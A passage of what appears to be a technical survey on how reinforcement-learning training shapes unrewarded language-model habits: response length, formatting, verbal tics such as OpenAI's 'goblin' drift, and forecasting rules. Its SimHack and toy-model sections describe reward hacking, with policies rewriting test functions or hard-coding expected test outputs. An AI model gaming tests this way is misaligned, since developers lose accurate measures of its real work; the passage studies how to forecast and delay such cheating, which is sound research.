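Suppose a model can solve a programming task in two styles, A and B, and both earn the same reward. At the KL-regularized optimum, the ratio of their probabilities is

new ratio = old ratio × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

With equal rewards, the last factor is 1. If A was one and a half times as common as B in the reference model, it still is at the optimum, though both may become more common as failed attempts become rarer.

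Policy-gradient training, the family to which PPO and GRPO belong, can behave differently on the way there. The alignment research group Geodesic illustrated this with a toy model in which each behavior has one adjustable number, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. An update changes each logit by

step size × probability × (reward − average reward)

Styles A and B have the same advantage, but the policy tries the commoner style more often, so that style gets the larger push.

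Suppose style A has a share of 0.3, style B 0.2 and failed attempts 0.5, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and a step size of 1. The average reward is 0.5. After one update, the logit of A rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, that of B rises by 0.10, and that of failure falls by 0.25. The ratio of A to B grows by a factor of exp(0.15 − 0.10), from 1.50 to about 1.58. After ten such updates, the shares are 64.5%, 27.6% and 7.9%, and the ratio is 2.34. Style B's share peaks at about 28.5% after the sixth update and then declines, even though B earns the same reward as A.

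In continuous time, the logarithm of the ratio grows at the rate

(p_A − p_B) × (best reward − average reward)

Both factors stay positive as long as A is ahead and some worse behavior remains, so A's lead can only grow. Geodesic credits the first proof of this result to Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) and gives a simpler one. Researchers call the pattern "rich-get-richer".

A KL penalty does not prevent the first step, because it has no effect while the policy still equals the reference model. Later it pulls the ratio back, and with exact updates it would in principle restore the old ratio by convergence. Real runs often stop long before that, or omit the penalty. The closed-form rule is therefore a weaker guide for properties that don't affect the reward than for properties that clearly increase it.

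Real training also estimates each update from a limited number of sampled responses. Geodesic simulated this with the two well-rewarded behaviors exactly tied at the start. Which one took over varied between runs, depending on which happened to be sampled in the first few steps. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced this variation. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) makes the related argument that random fluctuations during long training can accumulate into a steady loss of diversity, even between options of equal quality. If either effect is strong in practice, two runs of the same recipe may produce different habits, and a developer could not use measurements of the starting checkpoint to predict which habits a given run will produce.

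The starting shares also matter when rewards differ. Geodesic considered a toy model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly and has a cheat that always works, so an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average and the cheat earns 1. Suppose the policy attempts the honest solution 20% of the time, cheats 2% of the time and otherwise fails. The average reward is 0.18. The push on the honest solution is 0.20 × 0.62 = 0.124, while the push on the cheat is only 0.02 × 0.82 = 0.016, so the honest solution spreads first. But once failure is rare, only the cheat still earns more than average, and with enough training the toy model always ends up cheating. With small batches, some runs found the cheat early and never learned the honest solution.

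Geodesic says that the toy model does not prove that the same effects occur in language models, and that the details depend on the softmax with one logit per behavior. In a language model, behaviors share parameters and do not each have their own logit. The best evidence so far that the effects carry over comes from Barzdukas and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to start as known mixtures of behaviors and, according to Geodesic, saw similar dynamics under reinforcement learning. These mixtures were artificial, however. A more telling test, which Geodesic proposes, would give models a harmless habit such as calling bugs "goblins", vary how common the habit is at the start, and measure how much of it remains after training that does not reward it.

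### Forecasts from the starting checkpoint

A real forecast needs a closure assumption, which Soubki and colleagues did not specify. The simplest is that a property's advantage in reward stays the same throughout training. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) bases a forecasting rule on this assumption. The company used the rule while training Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters.

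The rule multiplies prevalence by advantage. Let a behavior have prevalence π (a number here, not the policy), and let its rewards lie g standard deviations above those of the other responses to the same prompt. Responses with the behavior then have an average advantage of g(1 − π) in GRPO's units, and the rest have −gπ. Each group pulls on the policy in proportion to its share times its advantage. Both pulls have the size gπ(1 − π) and they point in opposite directions, so L, the logarithm of the behavior's odds, changes at the rate

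dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

The constant κη represents the learning speed of a given training recipe. A behavior spreads if its g is positive and declines if its g is negative. Reflection describes a behavior with g near zero as frozen at its starting prevalence.

Biologists use replicator equations like these to model how the shares of competing types in a population change. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) also derives replicator-like dynamics for training with verifiable rewards, where they describe competition among responses that use the same strategy.

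Under this equation, a behavior's odds grow more slowly when it is rare, whereas at the KL-regularized optimum the odds of every behavior with the same reward gap grow by the same factor. If g is constant, a behavior that starts at 2% takes about 16 times as many updates to reach 50% as one that starts at 30%. A small difference in prevalence at the starting checkpoint can therefore determine whether a behavior becomes dominant within a run of a given length. This slow growth also explains why Reflection taught Beam by imitation to decline questions it could not answer before rewarding it for doing so, since a policy that almost never declines gives the reward little to reinforce.

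In the three-behavior example, the "frozen" and rich-get-richer results mostly agree, though the word "frozen" seems to suggest otherwise. Styles A and B both have positive g because each beats the average of everything else, which includes the failures. With these numbers, Reflection's equation gives faster growth in odds for A, the more common style, as Geodesic's model does. A behavior is frozen only if it is no more common among good responses than among bad ones. Even then, "frozen" can describe only the expected change, since the behavior's frequency may change by chance in a single run with small batches.

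To use the rule, Reflection measured π and g at the start from a few dozen groups of scored responses, fitted κη on one completed run, and reused that value for others. By the same reasoning, the reward itself should rise at a rate of κη times the standard deviation of rewards within a group, until it reaches a ceiling of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses to a prompt succeeds. Across 318 training runs, forecast and actual gains in the separate components of the reward had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 when the forecast used only the pass@k ceiling.

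That is a good result for measurements that take only a few dozen groups, but it concerns gains in reward. For unrewarded properties, Reflection reports that the rule predicted which misbehaviors would spread or decline under different reward functions, and describes using these predictions to choose measures against heavy templates and needless markdown. This is stronger evidence that the rule predicts the direction of change than that it accurately predicts how common a property will end up being.

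The rule has two weaknesses. It forecasts no change for any behavior that does not appear in the first sample, and 30 groups of 16 responses would more likely than not miss a behavior that occurs in one response in a thousand. The advantage g can also change during training, because the policy may get better at a behavior it first performed poorly, or a competing behavior may improve until the original one no longer has an advantage. It makes sense to measure g again at the early checkpoints and update the forecast.

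Prevalence alone can be a poor predictor, as work on reward hacking shows. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when cheating would take over in training on programming problems, and defined the onset as the first update at which at least half of the responses cheated. They used one loophole that let the policy write its own version of the test function, and another that let it see the example tests and hard-code their expected outputs. A policy that cheated more before training sometimes took much longer to reach the onset than one that cheated less. The onset also depended on the order of the prompts, the number of responses per prompt and the learning rate, and it varied by chance between repeated runs of the same recipe.

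SimHack is a simulator that learns such effects from earlier training runs. For each training prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct solution, a cheat and any other outcome. At each simulated update, it draws outcomes from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities using the learned effects. These include effects of one prompt on another, so rewarding a cheat on one problem can make cheating more likely on the rest. Running the simulation many times gives a range of possible onset times instead of a single estimate.

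Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset for eight unseen recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. The median predicted onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted and actual order of the recipes had a rank correlation of 0.85. Estimating each recipe's typical onset from five real runs of that recipe gave an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67, because the onset varies too much between runs for five to give a reliable estimate.

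They then used the simulator to choose the order of the prompts. Four orders designed with its help delayed the real onset of cheating by 96.6% on average relative to four ordinary ones, and the share of honest correct solutions before the onset was slightly higher. The common practice of going from easy problems to hard ones brought on cheating earlier than many alternatives did. Deng and colleagues suggest that late in such a run honest successes become rare and compete less well with the cheats. Sampling more responses per prompt also hastened the onset, probably because a rare cheat then has more chances to be found.

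Unlike the covariance rule and the Price equation, SimHack can forecast timing. It needs reference runs in the same training environment, with prompts from the same pool, and a detector that recognizes the behavior. Its tests cover only behavior that directly increases reward. A developer could give the simulator "contains a table" as an outcome instead of "cheats", but it is unknown whether the forecasts would be as good for a property with a weak or indirect link to reward.

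Forecasting from past runs does not explain why a trait spreads. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several AI organizations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that separates and measures the training pressures that make a trait more common. It is meant to let developers act on those pressures instead of on the resulting trait. The researchers tested the framework in experiments with several training pipelines.

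An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes a policy more likely to reason explicitly about how to earn reward. In each training environment, the policy can either reason this way or use skills specific to that environment. What it learns in one environment partly transfers to others. If reasoning about reward transfers at least as well as the specific skills and gives better results on average, every added environment strengthens it. In simulations, even a very rare tendency to reason this way took over once there were enough environments, and the number needed grew in a regular way as the starting tendency became rarer. This kind of forecast could help developers choose between mixes of training tasks, but it only covers broad strategies. To predict how many bullet points the next checkpoint will use, a developer has to measure how bullet points relate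 to reward on the tasks at hand.

The model treats every response as either reward-seeking or not and assumes that practice at one way of working does not improve the other. Its author warns against taking the details seriously until experiments support them, and proposes starting with small models where researchers can set the quantities themselves. The most useful idea for forecasting is that a trait's advantage has parts that change at different speeds: how well the trait works now, how fast the policy can get better at it, and how far each improvement carries over to other tasks. Reflection's rule accounts for only the first of these.

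## Length

By 2023, several research teams had noticed that language models wrote longer responses after training with PPO, and most of them blamed the algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) measured how much of the reward gain came from length alone. Its experiments and later ones suggest three causes: raters and reward models tend to prefer longer responses, some training losses treat long and short responses differently regardless of reward, and on some tasks more reasoning makes a correct answer more likely.

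### The experiments of 2023

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO in three settings, each with its own reward model trained on preference data. In WebGPT, the model answered open-ended questions, and the preferences came from human raters. In Stack, it answered technical questions, and the preferences came from Stack Exchange upvotes. In RLCD, it held conversations, and the preference pairs came from a language model instructed to write one better and one worse response. Average response length rose from 100 tokens to 230 in WebGPT, from 203 to 257 in Stack, and from 59 to 94 in RLCD.

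To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. These within-bin gains made up 2% of the total gain in WebGPT, 27% in RLCD and 53% in Stack. The rest came from longer responses. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because few of the trained model's responses were as short as the original model's. In a second WebGPT run with three times the KL penalty, within-bin gains made up 15% of the total. Stack responses started close to the length limit, so they had less room to gain reward by getting longer.

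The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

Here L is the target length, such as 250 tokens in Stack. Language models used in place of human raters preferred the policy trained for length to the starting model 56% of the time in WebGPT, 59% in Stack and 64% in RLCD. Ordinary PPO with a learned reward model was preferred 58%, 58% and 63% of the time. By this measure, the learned rewards added almost nothing beyond what training for length achieved.

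The judges were responding to more than length, however. When the researchers sampled eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest, the win rates were only 48%, 57% and 52%, although in WebGPT and RLCD these responses were longer than those of the length-trained policy. Training for length must have changed the content too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the win rate in RLCD fell from 64% to 51%.

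They also tried seven countermeasures. Each cell below gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO.

| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| KL penalty three times as strong | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Length penalty in the reward | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
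| Long responses left out of updates | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Reward standardized with running averages | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Preference pairs balanced by length | no result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Mismatched prompts and responses added as bad examples | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Reward model trained only on low-confidence pairs | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

"Failed" means the reward did not rise during training. Most of the countermeasures shortened responses compared with standard PPO, but only balancing the Stack pairs made them shorter than the starting model's. In the balanced pairs, the preferred response was longer as often as it was shorter by the same amount. The judges also preferred the balanced policy to standard PPO, but balancing worked less well elsewhere. In WebGPT it left the reward model with 53% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

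Singhal and colleagues concluded that the main cause was the reward models. Among eight responses to the same prompt, length and reward had an average correlation of 0.72 in WebGPT, 0.55 in Stack and 0.67 in RLCD. The preference data favored length much less strongly, since always choosing the longer response would have matched only 56%, 60% and 63% of the recorded preferences, respectively. The reward models had low confidence on most pairs. Most of their confident predictions, including most of the confident mistakes, favored the longer response. They may therefore have learned to favor length from a few easy pairs in which the longer response won, and then applied that rule everywhere.

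### Current reward models

Newer reward models still tend to score longer responses higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.27 between length and reward for two models trained to have no length bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compared several methods for removing the bias, and the best still left a correlation of 0.47. These figures come from different sets of responses, so they do not show a trend since 2023.

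A preference of this kind can still double the length of a chatbot's answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO against a leading open reward model from 2025. On Arena-Hard-Auto, where a judge model scores responses to difficult user requests, the average response grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343 and the score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. With a reward that shrank for responses longer than their group's average, the score reached 92.8 at 1,178 tokens, so the gain did not depend on the added length. For the 4-billion-parameter version, plain GRPO nearly tripled the length of responses on AlpacaEval and lowered the score from 40.1 to 33.9.

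DPO can lengthen responses too. Lamparth and colleagues cite 2024 work by Park and colleagues on verbosity after DPO, and Singhal and colleagues saw a similar link with length in their own DPO runs. The form of the loss may strengthen a length bias already in the preference pairs. DPO's implied reward adds up log-ratios over all tokens in a response, so a rise of 0.01 per token adds 3 to the sum for a 300-token response but only 1 for a 100-token response. If the preferred responses are usually the longer ones, small changes to many tokens are an easy way to reduce the loss. DPO does not sample responses during training, so developers will not see them getting longer unless they sample from checkpoints.

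Training on conversations can make a model's opening turns longer and its closing turns shorter. *EIBench* (2026) describes training a model to respond to an upset user, played by a simulator, with no term for length in the reward. Before training, the model's average turn length rose steadily over the conversation, from 78 characters to 161. After training, it peaked at 130 characters on the third turn and fell toward the end. A single average over all turns would mostly hide this change.

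### Losses that favor length

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but it also divides each response's contribution to the loss by the number of tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that this division introduces a bias even when the reward is perfect. Suppose a group has four responses, two correct and two wrong, so that the advantages are +1 and −1:

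| Response | Tokens | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token in Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 200 | +0.005 | +0.0005 |
| Correct, long | 800 | +0.00125 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, short | 200 | −0.005 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, long | 800 | −0.00125 | −0.0005 |

Per token, GRPO reinforces the short correct response four times as strongly as the long correct one, and discourages the short wrong response four times as strongly as the long wrong one. The policy therefore learns to write shorter correct responses and longer wrong ones.

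Liu, Chen and colleagues' fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides by a constant instead, here 1,000. It also omits division by the group's standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never answers correctly. The advantages in the last column are therefore ±0.5 before the division by 1,000.

The comparison of GRPO and Dr. GRPO used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, mathematics problems, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Length rose with reward under both, but under GRPO it kept rising after reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this later growth. On benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and had similar overall accuracy. A Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining gave a similar result. Much of its growth in length under GRPO came from the loss, but because accuracy rose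 at the same time, the growth could have been mistaken for the model learning to reason at length.

PPO code often divides by response length, although PPO's formula does not. Liu, Chen and colleagues found this division in all five open-source projects they checked. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every sequence has the same length.

How much this bias changes average length depends on whether right or wrong responses dominate the updates. In the table, the weights on the two short responses cancel, and so do those on the two long ones. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), right and wrong responses roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias has little effect there. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives some evidence that wrong responses affect length, since a simpler training method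 produced longer outputs when it learned from both right and wrong responses than when it learned from right ones alone.

The balance fails in GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), a variant of GRPO that compares old and new probabilities for whole responses instead of single tokens. Both algorithms use clipping, which ignores a sample once its probability has moved too far in one update. GSPO clips whole responses, and with common settings it clips more wrong ones than right ones. Updates then come mainly from correct responses, and dividing by length favors the shorter ones. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, changing only the loss between runs. Its responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

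Multiplying each response's loss by its length corrects GSPO by cancelling its division by length. With this correction, one text model's average response length rose from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest, rose from 11.8% to 14.7%. Another model's average length rose from 6,757 to 11,014 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.6%. Removing the division thus lengthened responses under GSPO, although it had shortened them under GRPO, so a developer can't assume that the "unbiased" loss produces shorter text.

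Practice still varies. The developers of K2-Horizon, a family of open models released in 2026, kept the division by response length so that a long episode would not outweigh a short one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends countering length growth with either averaging over the tokens within each response, which keeps the division, or Dr. GRPO, which removes it. Averaging within responses limits the total influence of long responses, but it also brings back the weaker per-token penalty on long wrong ones.

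### Reasoning that grows or shrinks

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer as DeepSeek trained it with verifiable rewards, starting directly from a pretrained model. Many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that its responses did include self-checking and self-questioning more often than the pretrained model's, but responses with such reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

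Some growth in response length seems to come from the tasks. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained their image-and-text model with GSPO on a broad set of science questions, and its responses became shorter. When they added mathematics problems that need more complex reasoning, responses grew longer under the same loss. Harder prompts raise a batch's average length, but in a fixed mixture that alone would not make length rise during training instead of falling. More likely, longer reasoning earned more reward on the new problems.

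Li and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the idea that difficulty drives growth. They used GRPO with verifiable rewards on a 7-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length:

| Test | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13,213 | 11,079 | 52.4% | 57.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 14,032 | 12,540 | 39.4% | 44.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 6,385 | 7,256 | 89.8% | 90.3% |
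| MATH500 | 3,994 | 5,006 | 92.1% | 92.1% |

Responses became shorter on the two hardest tests, where accuracy improved most. On MATH500 they became 25% longer with no gain in accuracy. Li and colleagues write GRPO's objective without the division by length, so this division may not have caused the increase, though training code does not always match the published formula.

The starting length may explain much of this. A response that reaches the length limit before giving an answer usually gets no reward, so a policy that often hits the limit can gain reward by writing less. In *Solvent* (2026), a model learning to plan the synthesis of chemical compounds initially hit the limit in 43% of its attempts. Over 49 updates, that share fell to 0.1% and the average length fell from 22,900 tokens to 6,100, while the reward rose. These trends reversed when training continued, so the developers went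 back to the checkpoint at update 49. *GlyphBench* (2026) reports a similar decline on reasoning problems. Average length fell from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700 and the share of truncated responses fell from 23% to 7%, while accuracy rose.

The covariance rule predicts this decline, but some recipes deliberately weaken the effect. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the model family's technical report, describes a recipe that counts truncated responses toward the group's average reward but does not update the policy on their tokens, so the policy is not penalized for using up its budget.

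The same report gives unusually detailed figures for agents, which work over many turns and receive text from tools as well as writing their own. The developers trained separate copies of a 375-billion-parameter model for different kinds of work:

| Task | Tokens per episode | Turns per episode | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office documents | 27,100 → 35,900 | 20.0 → 14.1 | 69.3% → 80.3% |
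| Tool use | 10,700 → 18,300 | 13.4 → 19.3 | 47.3% → 53.0% |
| Search | 53,700 → 62,000 | not given | 55.4% → 61.8% |

Episodes grew longer for all three agents. The document agent took fewer, longer turns, while the tool-use agent took more turns. The search agent's own writing grew only from 9,100 to 10,100 tokens. Most of the other 7,300 tokens added to its episodes were retrieved text. Its reward stopped improving after 20 updates, while the share of its episodes that reached the length limit rose from 14% to 22%.

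The developers warn that part of the growth may be an artifact. Their system trained on episodes as they finished, and long episodes finish late, so later batches would have contained more long episodes even if the agent's behavior on a given task had not changed. The loss also kept the division by length, and the figures don't separate its effect from that of the tasks.

### How much of the preference is bias

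A correlation between length and reward can be justified. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, acknowledges that people often prefer detailed answers and that the right correlation may not be zero. For example, an explanation with evidence can be better than a bare assertion, and it will usually be longer.

The best evidence that the preference for longer responses reflects real wishes is how it varies between people. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what users said they valued with how they rated responses. Length affected the ratings more than any other feature, although the survey of users' priorities had not included it. But it mattered less to people who had asked for shorter responses in other conversations. If raters simply mistook length for effort, there would be little reason to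 expect their ratings to match their requests.

Singhal and colleagues' reward models provide the best evidence of bias. Adding mismatched prompts and responses as bad examples cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to 0.35 in WebGPT, while accuracy in predicting preferences rose slightly, from 61.5% to 62.5%. Results in the other two settings were similar. Much of the correlation was therefore not needed to predict what raters chose. Li and colleagues' chat experiment also suggests bias. Its judge model scored the short answers slightly higher, which is more convincing because judge models tend to favor long ones.

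Experiments on human raters have had trouble separating length bias from substantive quality. In the data for *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, and people chose it 66.9% of the time. The researchers then had new versions written with the lengths reversed and asked the same people to judge again. They concluded that even this could not isolate the two effects. A good answer loses some of its content when cut to half its length, so the edit changes quality as well.

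Raters are probably reasonable to have some preference for longer answers, particularly when the alternative is terse. The case that length reflects bias is strongest for the growth during training. A policy that doubles its length under a reward model has gone far beyond the differences that raters saw, and in Li and colleagues' experiment none of that growth was needed for a higher score.

### Finding the cause in a run

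Before looking for a cause, a developer needs to confirm the drift on held-out prompts. For agents, it makes sense to count the tokens the model wrote separately from those tools returned. Reading a sample also helps, since the text may have become repetitive. *What Broke & Why* lists the signs of repetition as a flat or rising reward, a growing KL divergence and a falling score from an independent judge.

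The next step is to separate correct responses from wrong ones. Suppose correct responses average 1,000 tokens and wrong ones 3,000, and accuracy rises from 40% to 70%. The overall average falls from 2,200 tokens to 1,600 even if neither group's average changes. If wrong responses keep growing while correct ones stay the same or shrink, the loss is a likely cause. To check, the developer can start two short runs from the same checkpoint, one that divides the loss by response length and one that divides it by a constant. The constant also changes the size of the updates, so the learning rate may need adjusting to keep the comparison fair.

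The developer can test whether the reward favors length itself by adding or removing redundant sentences in finished responses and scoring them again. A purely verifiable reward, which checks only the final answer, should give both versions the same score, so a preference for length itself can mostly be ruled out in that case. Later in the run, the developer can use Singhal and colleagues' length bins to check whether the reward is still rising among responses of similar length.

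If responses grow longer because the tasks require it, the extra tokens should improve accuracy. To test this, the developer can cut off the trained policy's reasoning at the reference model's length, have it answer immediately, and compare its accuracy with that of its full-length responses. This test can overstate the need for length, because a policy that has learned to spread its reasoning over 5,000 tokens may do badly when stopped at 4,000, even if it could have learned a shorter method. Training a second copy with a mild length penalty avoids this problem. Li and colleagues did this with their 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 94.0% on MATH500 with 1,764 tokens per response, compared with 92.1% and 5,006 tokens under plain GRPO.

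## Formatting, verbal habits and loss of variety

A model can make a response look better organized without making it much longer, for example by turning a paragraph into bullet points. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena voters favored such formatting even when length was accounted for, but formatted responses may also have better content. To separate the effects of formatting and content, researchers have to change the formatting and leave the content alone.

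### Lists, bold type and emoji

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected responses that contained a given pattern, such as bold type, and made a version of each without it. Seven models that score or compare responses then chose between the two versions, with 200 pairs per pattern and a tie counted as half a win. An unbiased model would choose the version with the pattern about 50% of the time.

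| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 81% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99% | 89% | 97% | 78% |
| Pairwise-model | 97% | 94% | 71% | 64% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% | 35% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% |
| OffsetBias-RM | 78% | 84% | 28% | 38% |
| Zephyr (reward implied by DPO) | 38% | 50% | 27% | 72% |

Six of the seven reward models favored bold type, but the results for emoji ranged from 15% to 97%. A developer therefore has to test whether the reward model in use favors emoji. People's votes on Chatbot Arena favored bold type, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4 favored the same features, usually more strongly, and also favored emoji and links, which people did not.

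*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared models' judgments with people's on the same pairs of edited responses. It studied five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Each pair consisted of these two rewritten versions, so that side effects of rewriting would affect both. The researchers used 100 questions for each feature, and three people judged each pair. They tested four reward models and three language models used as judges.

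Given two versions of the same answer, the reward models preferred the one with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier one in 60.1%. Across all five features, they disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on lists, which people mostly preferred too. The reward models' training data also favored lists, though less strongly. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response had a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time.

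The preference for lists is thus the least clearly mistaken of the five. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with extra training pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature was rejected. This lowered the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, but raised it for lists from 12.6% to 17.3%.

Lists can still become a problem in the trained policy. The test questions were single sentences, and a list could answer many of them well, so the results don't show that people want lists in essays or condolence letters. Raters also judge one pair at a time, so choosing the list in every comparison doesn't show that they want one in every response.

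### From a few hundred pairs to a formatted policy

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also measured how much biased data it takes to create a preference for formatting. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses that GPT-4 had scored, and deleted the examples that contained the target pattern. They then added a few pairs in which a response with the pattern beat the same response without it, and trained a reward model on the mixture.

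| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not given | 79.5% |

About 100 added pairs, in a dataset of at most 71,600, were enough to raise the preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%. The deletion probably made this easier because it left no other pairs in which a list lost, whereas an ordinary dataset would contain some.

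The researchers then trained policies against these reward models. In the first experiment, they used DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already used many lists and a lot of bold type. Both became more common with all four reward models tested, including the one whose training data contained neither. Adding bold pairs to the reward model's data made the policy use more bold type.

A second experiment started from a model that used much less formatting and compared ordinary DPO with PPO and iterative DPO, which sample new responses during training. PPO and iterative DPO both led to more formatting than ordinary DPO did. One round of iterative DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and later rounds added more. In PPO and iterative DPO, each increase in formatting puts more formatted responses into the next batch, where the reward model can favor them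 again. This can't happen in ordinary DPO, which trains only on the starting model's responses.

Switching reward models may not remove the problem. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that reward models represent formatting, such as the asterisks that mark bold type, in early-layer features, and that the same features recur across models. The models differ in how heavily they rely on these features.

*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) extends the argument to punctuation. It suggests that raters, many of them technically educated, reward orderly prose with headers, lists and bold type, and may also reward em dashes because the dashes make prose seem precise. The claim about em dashes is a conjecture, but a developer could test it for a given reward model by replacing the dashes in finished responses with commas or parentheses and scoring both versions.

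### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

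The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

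The prompt could explain some of this, but the habit had also grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. Its staff used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

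The figure does not show how large the advantage was, or whether the creature words were mis-scored or were rewarded only because they appeared in responses that were more playful throughout. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the response again would help distinguish these two explanations.

The reward applied only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, but when OpenAI tracked the words during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. A simple explanation is that the same parameters produce both kinds of response. If training raises the log-odds of a rare word by 1 everywhere, the word becomes about 2.7 times as common. A rate of 1% under the Nerdy prompt would grow to 2.7%, and a rate of 0.01% elsewhere would grow to 0.027%. The second increase would be easy to miss in a small sample but noticeable across hundreds of millions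 of users.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that carried the habit further:

1. The Nerdy reward favors playful responses, and some of these contain creature words.
2. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, along with the words in them.
3. The policy uses creature words more often in the responses it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of these responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
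5. A model that learns from the examples uses the words more readily.

If that model is then trained with reinforcement learning on a similar reward, the habit is already more common at the start, and the loop repeats. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. A further search turned up "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon". Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

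Reusing responses in this way also makes the drift harder to detect by the usual comparison with the reference model. A reference model that has learned from earlier responses already has the habit, so the comparison shows only what the latest run added. A KL penalty toward that model would also help preserve the inherited habit. To detect it, a developer has to compare the new policy with an older model or with human writing.

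OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures less often afterward. OpenAI also removed the reward that favored creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, which is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt, which suppresses the habit in that product without changing the model itself. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction as telling the model not to mention these or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

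### Variety as a property of the whole distribution

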